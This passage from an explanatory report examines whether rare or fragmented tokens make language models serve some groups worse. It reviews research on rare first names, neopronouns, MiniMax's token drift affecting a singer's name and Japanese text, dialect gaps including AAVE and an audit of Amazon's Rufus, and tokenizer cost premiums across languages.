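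Loss can also exaggerate the problem. After "Dear Ms", even a perfect model cannot predict which surname comes next, so its loss on "Oyelaran" will be high, but this harms no one. Once the user has typed the name in the request, its spelling in the reply is almost fully predictable, so misspelling it is a real error. Averaging the loss over all appearances of a surname mixes these two situations. Counting how often the model copies the name correctly would be far more informative.

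### What a fairness claim has to show

These arguments imply that a token gap is unfair to a group only if four links hold:

- **The tokens mark a group.** Some group of people uses the tokens, or appears under them, much more than others do. Otherwise the gap is spread over everyone, as in the dilution example.
- **The model errs on them.** Its performance is worse than a good model's would be. Otherwise the high loss reflects only the unpredictability of language.
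- **The error reaches someone's use.** It spoils an answer, costs a person time, or affects a decision about them. Otherwise it sets back nobody's interests.
- **The developer could avoid it at acceptable cost.** Otherwise the harm may be real, but it is hard to call it indefensible.

The first three links establish that a group is harmed, and the last helps to make that harm a wrong. Each link needs different evidence. Researchers can check the group link by comparing how often different people use the tokens, and the error link by measuring excess loss or counting wrong answers. The use link requires tests on realistic tasks. For example, Harvey and colleagues tested the quality of answers from Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, because people usually use such a chatbot to get something done. The cost link requires a comparison with another way of building the model. A study of token losses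 alone, such as the weight decay experiment, can address only part of the error link.

A surname, the name of a medicine and a spam phrase might all be equally rare, but the links hold to very different degrees:

| | Marks a group? | Model errs? | Reaches someone's use? | Avoidable at acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oyelaran" | Yes, mainly people of Yoruba descent | Only if it gets a name wrong that it could have known | Yes, in letters, forms and records | Probably, at least for copying |
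| "eliglustat" | Partly, people with a rare disease | If it confuses the medicine with another | Yes, and possibly with grave results | Probably, by looking it up |
| "ch3ap r3plica watch3s" | No | Perhaps | Hardly ever | Possible, but of little use |

The surname "Oyelaran" gives the strongest fairness claim, if models do get such names wrong. These errors are probably easy to avoid, because a model can copy a name from a request without knowing anything about it, and a program could compare the names in the request with those in the reply. It is harder to say whether the claim depends on belonging to a disadvantaged group. The old English surname "Featherstonehaugh" is also rare, and a misspelling would annoy its owner just as much, but its owners are not a disadvantaged group. Microsoft's toolkit checks only fairness between groups, though its description mentions other conceptions, such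 as fairness between individuals. If fairness is judged between individuals, the owners of both names have the same complaint. The errors on "Oyelaran" are worse under group fairness if models generally handle Yoruba surnames badly and English ones well.

Eliglustat and miglustat have very similar names and both treat Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, but their doses differ. A patient could come to serious harm if a chatbot confused them. Pinto and colleagues mention specialised vocabulary of this kind as another reason to worry about rare tokens. The link to a group is weaker than for the surname, but people with rare diseases may still get worse answers than people with common ones, and the most common form of Gaucher disease is especially frequent among Ashkenazi Jews. Still, most people would call the confusion dangerous before they called it unfair. A developer should probably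 fix it before the surname problem, even though the fairness claim is weaker.

The spam phrase fails at the group link, and almost nobody needs a model to predict it well. A spam filter does have to recognise the phrase, but everyone who receives email has an interest in that. A fairness problem would arise if the filter treated unfamiliar tokens as a sign of spam and blocked Ms Oyelaran's letter to the landlord. The complaint would then be about her surname, and all four links could hold.

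## Do rare tokens lead models to mishandle people's names and pronouns?

Experiments directly show that rare tokens can lead language models to mishandle newly coined pronouns such as "xe" and the name of one Chinese singer. Researchers have also shown that models represent rare first names differently from common ones, but they have not shown that people with rare names get worse answers.

### Which names are rare

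Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, made the first close study of how a name's frequency affects the way language models process it. They used mortgage applications and birth records to label each of 3,757 US first names with the most common race and gender of the people who have it. They then counted how often the names appear in reconstructions of the training text of four models: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. The table gives the median counts in Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, and in C4, the web collection used to train T5. The last column gives the share of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps as a single token.

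| Names mostly of | Wikipedia | C4 | Single token in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 163,014 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 125,743 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 66,661 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 30,760 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 41,710 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 32,257 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 13,149 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 16,843 | 8.1% |

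White men's names were the most common in all four collections that Wolfe and Caliskan examined. Gender mattered at least as much as race, since Black men's names were more than three times as common as white women's in both collections shown here. But these are counts per name, and a name that few people have will be rare in any text. Wolfe and Caliskan did not adjust for the number of people with each name, so the table does not show whether writers mention Black women less often, relative to their numbers, than other people.

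Common names were much more likely to be single tokens. The Spearman correlation between a name's frequency and its being a single token, which would be 1 if the two rankings agreed completely, was 0.835 for BERT and 0.630 for T5, with the other models in between. According to the paper's text, white men's names were the most likely to be single tokens in every model, but in its table, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 54.1% of Black women's names whole and 53.5% of white men's, so one figure looks wrong.

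Wolfe and Caliskan also tested how much the models use context to interpret a name. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and put every other name in its place, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". A model computes a vector for the name in each sentence, and the vector normally shifts with the surrounding words. They measured the shift with

self-similarity = average cosine similarity between the name's vectors, over all pairs of sentences

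Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a self-similarity near 1 means context makes little difference. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models. The correlation between frequency and self-similarity ranged from −0.523 to −0.763, depending on the model and layer.

The models also tended to move the vectors of rare names further from their initial values. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models overfit, tying a rare name to the few contexts where it appeared in training. A simpler explanation for some of the result might be that when a tokenizer splits a name, the pieces always appear next to each other, so part of their context never changes.

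Wolfe and Caliskan measured whether each name's vector was closer to those of pleasant or unpleasant words. In their most quoted result, rarer names of racial minorities tended to be closer to the unpleasant words in BERT, with a correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness. But with a shorter word list, the correlation in BERT was −0.021, and in the other three models it ranged from −0.139 to 0.229 across both lists. These results only weakly support a general claim that rarity leads models to associate a name with unpleasant words.

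In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly the model associated it with family rather than career, so greater frequency did not always help either. More text about a group can evidently teach a model stereotypes about that group along with its names.

This study supports only one of the four links in the fairness argument, the group link, and only for US names. A model can answer correctly even when a name's vector changes little with context, so the error link and any effect on users are assumptions. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest training on more text about minorities and changing the training objective, but they tested neither.

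### Is it the token or the group?

Black women's names tend to be rare and to be split into several tokens. If a model treats these names differently, the cause could be the splitting or what the model has learned about Black women. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate these explanations using 686 names sorted by race, gender and the number of tokens BERT's tokenizer produces for each.

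They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on anyone's name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or 3.4%. This gave each name a profile of 736 rates, one per word.

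An and Rudinger then tried to predict from a name's profile which of two groups it belonged to. If the model treated both groups alike, they would be right about half the time. With BERT, they were right nearly every time in most comparisons. They could separate Black women's names from white women's even when every name was a single token, so race had an effect apart from the number of tokens. Among Black women's names, they could also separate those of one token from those of three, which shows that the number of tokens mattered apart from race and gender. Both effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

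Small differences can produce near-perfect separation. If a model errs slightly more often on many of the 736 words, those differences can add up to a recognisable pattern. The separation also doesn't show that the model does worse on one group. An and Rudinger did not sort the names by frequency, so some of the apparent effect of token count may come from how often the name appeared in the model's training data.

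They tried to remove the differences by training BERT further on a set of questions 16 times as large, with names spread evenly over races, genders and token counts. This had little effect, which suggests that the differences come mainly from pre-training. They also argue that the unequal treatment would still be a fairness problem if tokenization turned out to be the main cause, and that knowing the cause would only help engineers fix it. This argument applies to every study in this area.

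### Larger tests of names

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, the largest study of names and tokenizers, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all of them.

Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with white people stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with 46.4% of those associated with Asian people and Pacific Islanders and 17.6% of those associated with Black people. The share was highest for white men's names, at 64.8%, and lowest for Black women's, at 12.1%.

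Nayeem and Rafiei also adjusted for the length of each name and the number of people in their data who have it, which Wolfe and Caliskan had not done. Based on the raw percentages, the odds of being a single token were 0.24 times as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated ones. After adjustment for these two factors and gender, the ratio was 0.42, so they explain part of the difference but not all of it. Some of the rest may arise because names such as "Grant" are also surnames, places or ordinary words, so they appear in text for other reasons.

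To find out whether this matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in three small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B), and the other took two or three tokens. Both names came from the same racial and gender group and were similar in length and frequency. The researchers put the names into prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending. At a middle layer of the model, they read off the probabilities of a set of adjectives and calculated

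score = Σ (probability of the adjective) × (weight of the adjective)

On the half of the pairs set aside for testing, single-token names scored higher by 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for medical concern and 0.051 for lending. For fellowships, "excellent" has a weight of 5, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13, so a difference of 0.131 is equivalent to moving 2.6 percentage points of probability from a neutral word to "excellent".

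These averages hide large differences between models. The gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366 in Qwen but never exceeded 0.026 in Llama, and the gap for lending was reversed in Ministral. The models associated single-token names more strongly with whatever the task was about, good or bad, so the pattern is not simply favouritism. In the medical prompts, for example, a higher score means more weight on words like "worried" and "ill".

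Most importantly, by the last layer, just before the output, the fellowship gap had shrunk and the gaps for hiring and medical concern had reversed, so only lending still clearly favored single-token names. Nayeem and Rafiei did show that artificially shifting a name's vector along a direction such as competence changes the model's later choices, but this does not show that the natural difference between two names is large enough to change a decision. They also do not claim that tokenization causes the gaps, because they could not tell how often each name appeared in the models' training text.

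*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) reports a simpler test, in which five small open models chose which of two names better fitted sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference. All five models leaned towards more popular names, though one did so only slightly. The order of the options mattered far more than anything about the names, with the models between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the name listed first. All the names were among the 500 most popular for their decade and gender, so the test provides little evidence about really rare names.

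These studies establish the group link more firmly than Wolfe and Caliskan could. But none of them measures how often a model misspells or replaces a name that a user has typed, the error that would matter to Ms Oyelaran.

### Pronouns that the tokenizer breaks up

Some non-binary people use newly coined pronouns, called neopronouns, instead of "he", "she" or "they". One of the most widely used sets is "xe", "xem" and "xir", as in "Xe forgot xir keys". Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tokenization Matters* that splitting these words into several tokens makes models misgender the people who use them, by referring to them with the wrong pronouns.

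They trace the problem to the tokenizer. Neopronouns were rare in the text used to build it, so it splits many of them. The tokenizer they studied has an entry for "xe" but cuts "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xirself" into "x", "ir" and "self". Forms of "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens, compared with 1.87 for neopronouns. They argue that because the pieces occur in many unrelated words, their vectors carry little information about pronouns. The model then fails to learn that "xem" is a pronoun and uses a familiar one instead.

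Ovalle and colleagues tested this on four models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each test item stated a person's pronouns, then gave a sentence with a pronoun missing, such as one in which a fan asks Casey for an autograph. The model's answer was the pronoun of the right grammatical form that it gave the highest probability. The smallest model was correct 96.8% of the time for "he", 71.6% for "she" and 0.7% for "xe". The largest did no better on "xe", at 0.3%.

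The models also made grammatical errors. When offered versions of the sentences with a stray "the" or "those" before the pronoun, the smallest model preferred an ungrammatical version 85% of the time for "xe", compared with 24% for "he". The model seems to have treated "xe" as a noun.

These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because neopronouns are rare as well as fragmented. The next experiment separated the two. Ovalle and colleagues gave each form of "xe" its own token, with a new vector, and trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some of the pronouns with forms of "xe". They compared this with the same training under the original tokenizer. In some runs they adjusted the whole model, and in others only the token vectors. With "xe" in 10% of the biographies, the percentages of correct pronouns were:

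| Training | "he" | "she" | "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Whole model, original tokens | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| Whole model, own tokens | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
| Token vectors only, original tokens | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| Token vectors only, own tokens | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

Training on biographies that included "xe" raised accuracy on the pronoun from 0.7% to 14.5%. Giving the pronouns their own tokens raised it to 37.8% with the same biographies, so splitting the pronouns into pieces was a cause of the errors and not just a sign of their rarity. The model's best result was 58.4%, when half the biographies used "xe", which was still far below its accuracy on "he". When 10% of the biographies used "xe", the method that worked best for "xe" lowered accuracy on "he" by 12 points, while training the whole model lowered it by only 2.

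Tests that ask a model to choose from a list of pronouns have a weakness, which is that choosing a pronoun is different from writing freely. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted three tests of misgendering so that each could be run both ways. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". On a version of the test that Ovalle and colleagues used, the correlation between the two results ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, so a model's choice on a given item hardly predicted what it would write. The researchers also read 2,400 generated texts and found behaviour that the automatic tests miss, such as avoiding pronouns altogether or adding other gendered words.

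### Newer models and common pronouns

Larger models now do much better on the simple version of this task. On the original benchmark, published in 2023, models averaged 7.6% accuracy on neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the benchmark with an extended set of questions, and GPT-4o chose the right form of "xe" 96.1% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 100%. If these two models' tokenizers split most neopronouns, as other tokenizers do, a capable model can largely overcome fragmentation, at least when the user states the pronouns and only one person is involved.

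Rarity can't explain DeepSeek-V3's low score of 46.5% on "xe", because it scored even lower, 21.0%, on the more common "he". When given a few worked examples, it reached 92.6% on "xe" and 77.9% on "he". Its low scores without examples were probably due to giving the wrong kind of answer to the question.

The remaining errors still follow frequency to some extent. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), most models handled "he" and "she" best, followed by "they", then "xe", "ze" and "ey", then rarer sets such as "thon" and "ae". Nearly all the models tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", which is a representational harm as well as poor service.

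The position of "they" in that list is a problem for any explanation based on rare tokens. "They" is one of the most common words in English and always a single token, yet accuracy on it in the 2023 benchmark was only 31.0%, compared with 75.9% on "he" and "she". Its use for one named person is rare even though the word is common, so a count of rare tokens would miss this failure.

Models also get common pronouns wrong when a text mentions a second person. Suppose that a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she", and the model has to continue a sentence about the technician. In earlier tests, a single sentence about the second person reduced accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no mistakes. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes inside ten models and found three competing processes. One retrieves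 the pronoun the text used for the technician, one repeats the most recent pronoun, and one supplies the pronoun that fits the stereotype of the job. A mixture of the three predicted 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. The researchers left out "xe" because tokenizers usually split its forms, so they explain only errors on common words.

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on the traditional German pronouns "er" and "sie" and the neopronouns "xier" and "en". The models almost never chose a neopronoun when a sentence contained only a gender-neutral noun, but they could reproduce one that an earlier sentence had used. Accuracy fell for all four pronouns when the text also mentioned a second person, and it was somewhat lower for neopronouns throughout. Mewes and colleagues describe the result as a quality-of-service difference.

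Neopronouns are clearly tied to a group, because the words exist for the people who use them. Small models handle them worse than common pronouns, and Ovalle and colleagues' experiment traces part of the error to the tokens. Stronger models now have this problem mainly in harder texts. Psychological research cited by Mewes and colleagues finds that misgendering causes distress, but the tests of models use artificial sentences and do not show how often a chatbot misgenders its actual users. Adding a few new tokens and altering some biographies was enough to help a very small model, but none of these studies tried the same on a large one.

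### The singer whose name a model could not write

In 2026, users of the Chinese company MiniMax's M2 models noticed that the models had trouble writing "Ma Jiaqi" (马嘉祺), the name of the leader of the boy band Teens in Times. The company posted an explanation on May 9, according to taibo.cn's *MiniMax responds with a lengthy article* (2026). The explanation is unusually informative because outsiders can rarely compare a commercial model before and after post-training.

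The model could state the singer Ma Jiaqi's band and debut date, and it wrote a correct introduction when a user gave his name and asked for one. It failed when the question did not contain his name, such as when a user asked who leads the band.

The model must have lost the ability to produce the name "Ma Jiaqi" during post-training, where fewer than five samples contained the token for "Jiaqi". The pre-trained model could complete a sentence about the band's leader with the right name, but the post-trained model could not. MiniMax first suspected the tokenizer, which encodes the name as two tokens, "Ma" and "Jiaqi". The two characters of "Jiaqi" seldom occur together, so their combined token might have received too little pre-training. MiniMax ruled this out because the token's reading vector had a normal length and the vectors closest to it belonged to other Chinese celebrities.

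Engineers then compared the token's vectors before and after the supervised part of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations. The reading vector had hardly changed, but the prediction vector had changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary. Its neighbours had been mostly Chinese names but now included fragments of code and the markers that the model uses to call software tools. This explains why the model could still read the name but not produce it. The change also fits how training works. Training pushes a token's prediction vector whenever the token is a wrong answer, and almost no samples had this token as the right answer, which would have pulled the vector back.

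Some tokens had drifted so far that the model could not copy them. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for "land tax" three times, it wrote a different word that shares the first character. These failures show that it is not always safe to assume a model will find rare names easy to copy.

The drift was not confined to a few names. MiniMax counted a token as affected if the cosine similarity between its old and new prediction vectors was below 0.95:

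| Language or script | Tokens in vocabulary | Drifted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8,787 | 2,607 | 29.7% |
| Arabic | 6,082 | 265 | 4.4% |
| Chinese | 38,900 | 1,498 | 3.9% |
| Russian | 3,928 | 147 | 3.7% |
| English and other Latin-script text | 133,798 | 4,731 | 3.5% |
| Korean | 3,919 | 131 | 3.3% |

More English and Latin-script tokens than Japanese ones had drifted, but a far larger share of the Japanese tokens had. Many of these were everyday expressions, such as those for "properly" and "might". They had been reasonably common in pre-training, but the example conversations contained very little Japanese. Users had already complained that the model sometimes slipped into other languages while writing Japanese, and MiniMax concluded that the two problems had the same cause.

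### Repeating the whole vocabulary

To fix this, MiniMax randomly divided the 200,064 tokens in its vocabulary into lists of about 8,000, and turned each list into a conversation in which the user asks the model to repeat the list and the model does so. One pass through the vocabulary takes about 25 lists, so about 500 conversations included every token at least 20 times. The company added these conversations to its usual post-training data and compared the resulting model with one trained without them.

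With the extra conversations, no token's similarity fell below 0.97. The new model named Ma Jiaqi as the band's leader and repeated "land tax" correctly. The share of answers containing Russian characters fell from 47 in 100 to 1 in 100 for a Japanese question about New Year's gifts of money, a drop far too large to be chance. For a question about a shrine on Mount Fuji, it fell from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, which could be chance. The new model passed 13 of 16 targeted checks and the old one passed 4, but MiniMax had picked these cases because it knew or suspected that the old model would fail them.

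The results for Korean are unclear because MiniMax gives two different figures for the old model. In its table, Chinese characters appear in 49% of the old model's answers to a Korean prompt and 38% of the new model's. Below the table, MiniMax gives the old model's figure as 30% and concludes that the repair did not help. Even if 49% is correct, a fall from 49 to 38 in 100 answers could be chance. MiniMax suspects that the real cause is training data that mixes Chinese and Korean, which fits the fact that only a small share of Korean tokens had drifted.

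The repair also restored many junk tokens. The tokens that had drifted furthest included advertising phrases that the tokenizer had picked up from spam websites, such as one for unofficial servers of an online game. Repeating the whole vocabulary protects these phrases as much as it protects a singer's name. MiniMax mentions deleting such tokens as an alternative, but someone would have to decide which tokens are junk. The company's spam list includes a phrase meaning "painless abortion", which the old model shortened to "abortion". The missing word might well matter to a patient asking about the procedure.

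A developer may need to prevent this drift during training rather than fix it afterwards. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) examines similar drift in models that learn a new subject from text in which many tokens never appear. Changing a setting during training prevented the drift, whereas editing the prediction vectors after training recovered at most 4.6% of what the models had forgotten. MiniMax's repetition exercises were also preventive, since they were part of post-training.

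The case of Ma Jiaqi establishes the error link unusually well, because the same model could write the name before post-training. It also supports the use link, since ordinary users ran into the failure. The 500 synthetic conversations suggest that avoiding the failure took little data, although MiniMax does not report whether they affected the model's general abilities. People who share the name have a complaint as individuals, but the evidence does not show that the model served them worse because of any group they belong to. Ma Jiaqi is a celebrity with a Chinese name, and Chinese tokens drifted barely more often than English ones.

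The Japanese result is a better example of unfairness because it affects speakers of a particular language, the answers were visibly wrong, and the repair fixed nearly all of them on the prompt that had failed most often. MiniMax checked for Russian text in the answers to only two Japanese prompts, so the overall size of the problem is uncertain. But the affected expressions were rare only in the conversations the company chose for post-training, not in Japanese itself.

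## Do rare tokens explain why some dialects and languages are served worse?

Rare tokens explain at most part of why language models serve speakers of some dialects and languages worse. Models make more mistakes in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than in standard American English, and far more in Yoruba than in English. Text in these varieties also contains more words that were rare in the tokenizers' training data. Both problems could arise because developers train models on little text in these varieties. A shortage of text makes words rare, but it also means the model learns less about grammar, idioms and facts, which a count of rare tokens wouldn't measure. To find out how much the tokens matter, researchers have to change the tokens and keep everything else the same.

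### The same problem in two dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the source of the dialect gap by comparing pairs of English texts with the same meaning. Some pairs consisted of a tweet in AAVE and a rewrite in standard English. On these pairs, seven tokenizers produced an average of 7 more tokens per 100 words for the AAVE version. For example, a tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

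Even this small difference may be partly due to informal writing. Harvey and colleagues examined the same tweets and found that the people who rewrote them had been told to replace acronyms, remove emoticons and correct punctuation. The rewriters also removed many swear words, although they had been told to keep nearly all of them.

Yang then tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both dialects. When the models reasoned step by step, they scored as follows:

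| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

All eight models also did worse on AAVE when they had to answer without reasoning first. The gap averaged 3.4 points over the 16 comparisons. For a strong model, a gap of about that size is a large relative increase in errors. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the standard problems wrong and 12.0% of the AAVE ones, about a third more. Some gaps on single subjects were larger, such as Llama-3 8B's drop in accuracy from 88.3% to 77.0% in mathematics, and in a few cases the model did better on AAVE.

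Yang reports no human scores on the two versions, so some of the gap could come from problems that became ambiguous in the rewriting.

Indian and Singaporean English also show that token counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Yang used texts that a program had converted from standard English into five dialects. The Indian and Singaporean versions took fewer tokens than the originals, but the models' perplexity on them was typically four to five times as high. The AAVE versions took more tokens, but perplexity on them was only about three times as high. The program's output may read oddly even to people who speak these dialects, which would also raise perplexity.

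### Reading one character at a time

To test the tokenizer's role more directly, Yang split the problems into single characters before giving them to nine models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. This needs no retraining, because a model's vocabulary includes single characters as well as longer pieces. With this split, "building" and "buildin'" are equally fragmented.

If the way the tokenizer splits text caused the errors on AAVE, the accuracy gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, as expected from chance. With either way of reading, the models' predictions of what would come next were less certain for the AAVE text in 93% of the pairs. A simple classifier could still identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state just before it answered, with at least 86% accuracy for every model.

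This is good evidence against the idea that the models fail because the tokenizer splits the words in a user's question awkwardly. Changing only how these models' input is tokenized would probably not help AAVE speakers.

The test cannot rule out that tokenization hurt the models' learning during training. All nine models learned English from ordinary tokens. If the tokenizer split a word such as "finna" (about to) throughout the training text, the models may have learned less about it, and spelling the word out after training does not supply the missing knowledge.

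The test also doesn't change how rare a word was in training. A word that appeared 50 times is just as unfamiliar when the model reads it letter by letter. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of fragmentation, but it doesn't show whether frequency matters.

A better experiment would train several models on the same text with different tokenizers. Ovalle and colleagues did something close to this with the pronoun "xe", and their model made fewer mistakes once each form of the pronoun had its own token. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when in training the dialect gap arises.

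### Unpredictable text and wrong answers

Nine base models had a higher loss on the AAVE problems than on the standard ones, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, which corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity. By the earlier rule for diluted gaps, a token gap of 7 nats would produce this difference only if AAVE text contained 8 percentage points more rare tokens than standard text. Yang did not count rare tokens, but common words in unfamiliar constructions seem likely to account for much of the difference. Some of it may be unavoidable, since even a perfect model would initially assign a higher probability to the more common dialect.

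Yang also compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. If a model learned mainly from a text's meaning, the standard English and AAVE versions of a problem should produce similar gradients. Their average cosine similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard English problem had almost the same effect as translating it into AAVE, with a similarity of 0.36.

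The low gradient similarity Yang measured suggests that what a model learns from standard English carries over poorly to AAVE, which matters for a dialect with little training text of its own. But across all the models, gradient similarity had almost no relation to whether a model solved the problem in both dialects. The measurements also don't establish Yang's stronger conclusion that models find AAVE harder to learn from than unrelated standard text. Training teaches a model to predict wording, so different wording produces different gradients even when the meaning is the same, and unrelated standard problems share a format and many stock phrases.

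Deleting 15% of the characters raised the problems' perplexity to about 2.1 times that of the originals, compared with 1.65 times for AAVE. It must also have broken many words into unusual pieces. Yet AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while none of the kinds of damage that Yang tried, nor translation into other languages, lowered it by more than 1.23. If unpredictable, fragmented text were the main reason for wrong answers, the deletions should have lowered accuracy more than AAVE did. Perhaps the models had seen enough mistyped standard English to interpret it, but too little AAVE to do the same.

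The gap may also come from post-training, in which developers often use a reward model to score answers so that training can favour the better ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after the standard English and AAVE versions of each problem. Eight scored the answer differently depending on the dialect, but not in a consistent direction. On average, the scores favoured standard English in programming problems and AAVE in logic and planning, and all the differences were small. One 8-billion-parameter reward model favoured standard English when its developers built it on a base model, and AAVE when they built it on the instruction-tuned version.

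The reward models did not penalise individual dialect words when Yang asked them to score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The question is odd, and "Calculate" is a poor answer to it in any dialect, so the result does not show that reward models favour AAVE. But it is evidence against the idea that post-training steers models away from individual rare dialect tokens.

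### An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant

Benchmark problems differ from what people ask a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues measured quality-of-service harm in Amazon's Rufus, a widely used product. They took 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or examples, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" and "Where is my order?" They used the same conversion program as Yang to put each question into AAVE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard version. They wrote each version in four ways: unchanged, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in Amazon's app.

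An answer counted as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong or ignored the product on the page. Rufus gave incorrect answers significantly more often in AAVE, Indian English and Singaporean English than in standard English, and unsure answers significantly more often in Indian English and Singaporean English. Rufus could often recover the meaning of a mistyped question in standard English, but it did so less often in the other dialects. Prompts that combined dialect with typing errors had the highest rates of unsure and incorrect answers.

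AAVE and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?", and this omission caused many of Rufus's failures. When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the verb was missing, it answered incorrectly in 25 of 36 cases (69%), because it searched for other products instead of using the product page.

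Rare tokens cannot explain this failure, because the question has the same ordinary words as before except for the missing verb, which is one of the most common words in English. The unfamiliar part was the arrangement of the words, so a developer who monitored only the loss on rare tokens would never have noticed the problem. It also looks fairly easy to fix, since Amazon could train Rufus on questions without the verb.

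The audit shows that the wording of a question can spoil an answer a shopper needs, but not how often this happens to real shoppers. No speaker of the dialects wrote the prompts, and people who leave out "is" in conversation may include it when they type to a shop. The program left some Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, which may be why Rufus did no worse on that dialect. It changed some Appalachian prompts so much that the researchers had to generate them again. Amazon may also have improved Rufus since 2025.

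### What a sentence costs in different languages

Differences between languages are much larger than those between dialects of English. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, introduced the idea of tokenizer parity, which holds when a tokenizer needs about the same number of tokens for the same content in two languages. They measure departures from parity with a ratio:

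premium of language A over language B = tokens for a sentence in A / tokens for its translation in B

They calculated premiums over English from 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. With the tokenizer that GPT-4 used at the time, the premium was 1.5 for Portuguese, 1.6 for Italian, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One of the Shan words for "you" took nine tokens. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl found a similar pattern with the same tokenizer in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025). An average sentence took 357 tokens in the Myanmar script and 50 in the Latin script.

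Petrov and colleagues identify three consequences for users: companies that charge by the token charge more for the same task, answers take longer, and less text fits into what a model can read at once. These harms don't depend on how well the model understands the language, so a Shan speaker who got perfect answers would still pay many times more for them.

Many of the extra tokens are avoidable. The tokenizer of Meta's translation model NLLB, which was trained on all 200 of the model's languages, used only 1.9 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. Removing the vocabulary would not close the gap, however. A model that reads raw bytes still needed 3.9 times as many tokens for Shan, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for every Shan consonant and accent mark but only one for an English letter.

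A language can also have a high premium without its tokens being rare. Many of the small pieces that make up a Shan word are common, so a model could predict every token type well and still serve Shan speakers poorly.

Fragmentation can also have causes other than a shortage of text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer that split Nepali words into too many pieces because the rule that divides text before merging begins did not count Nepali vowel signs as letters. The tokenizer's developers first collected more Nepali text, which did not help.

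### Does fragmentation make a model worse at a language?

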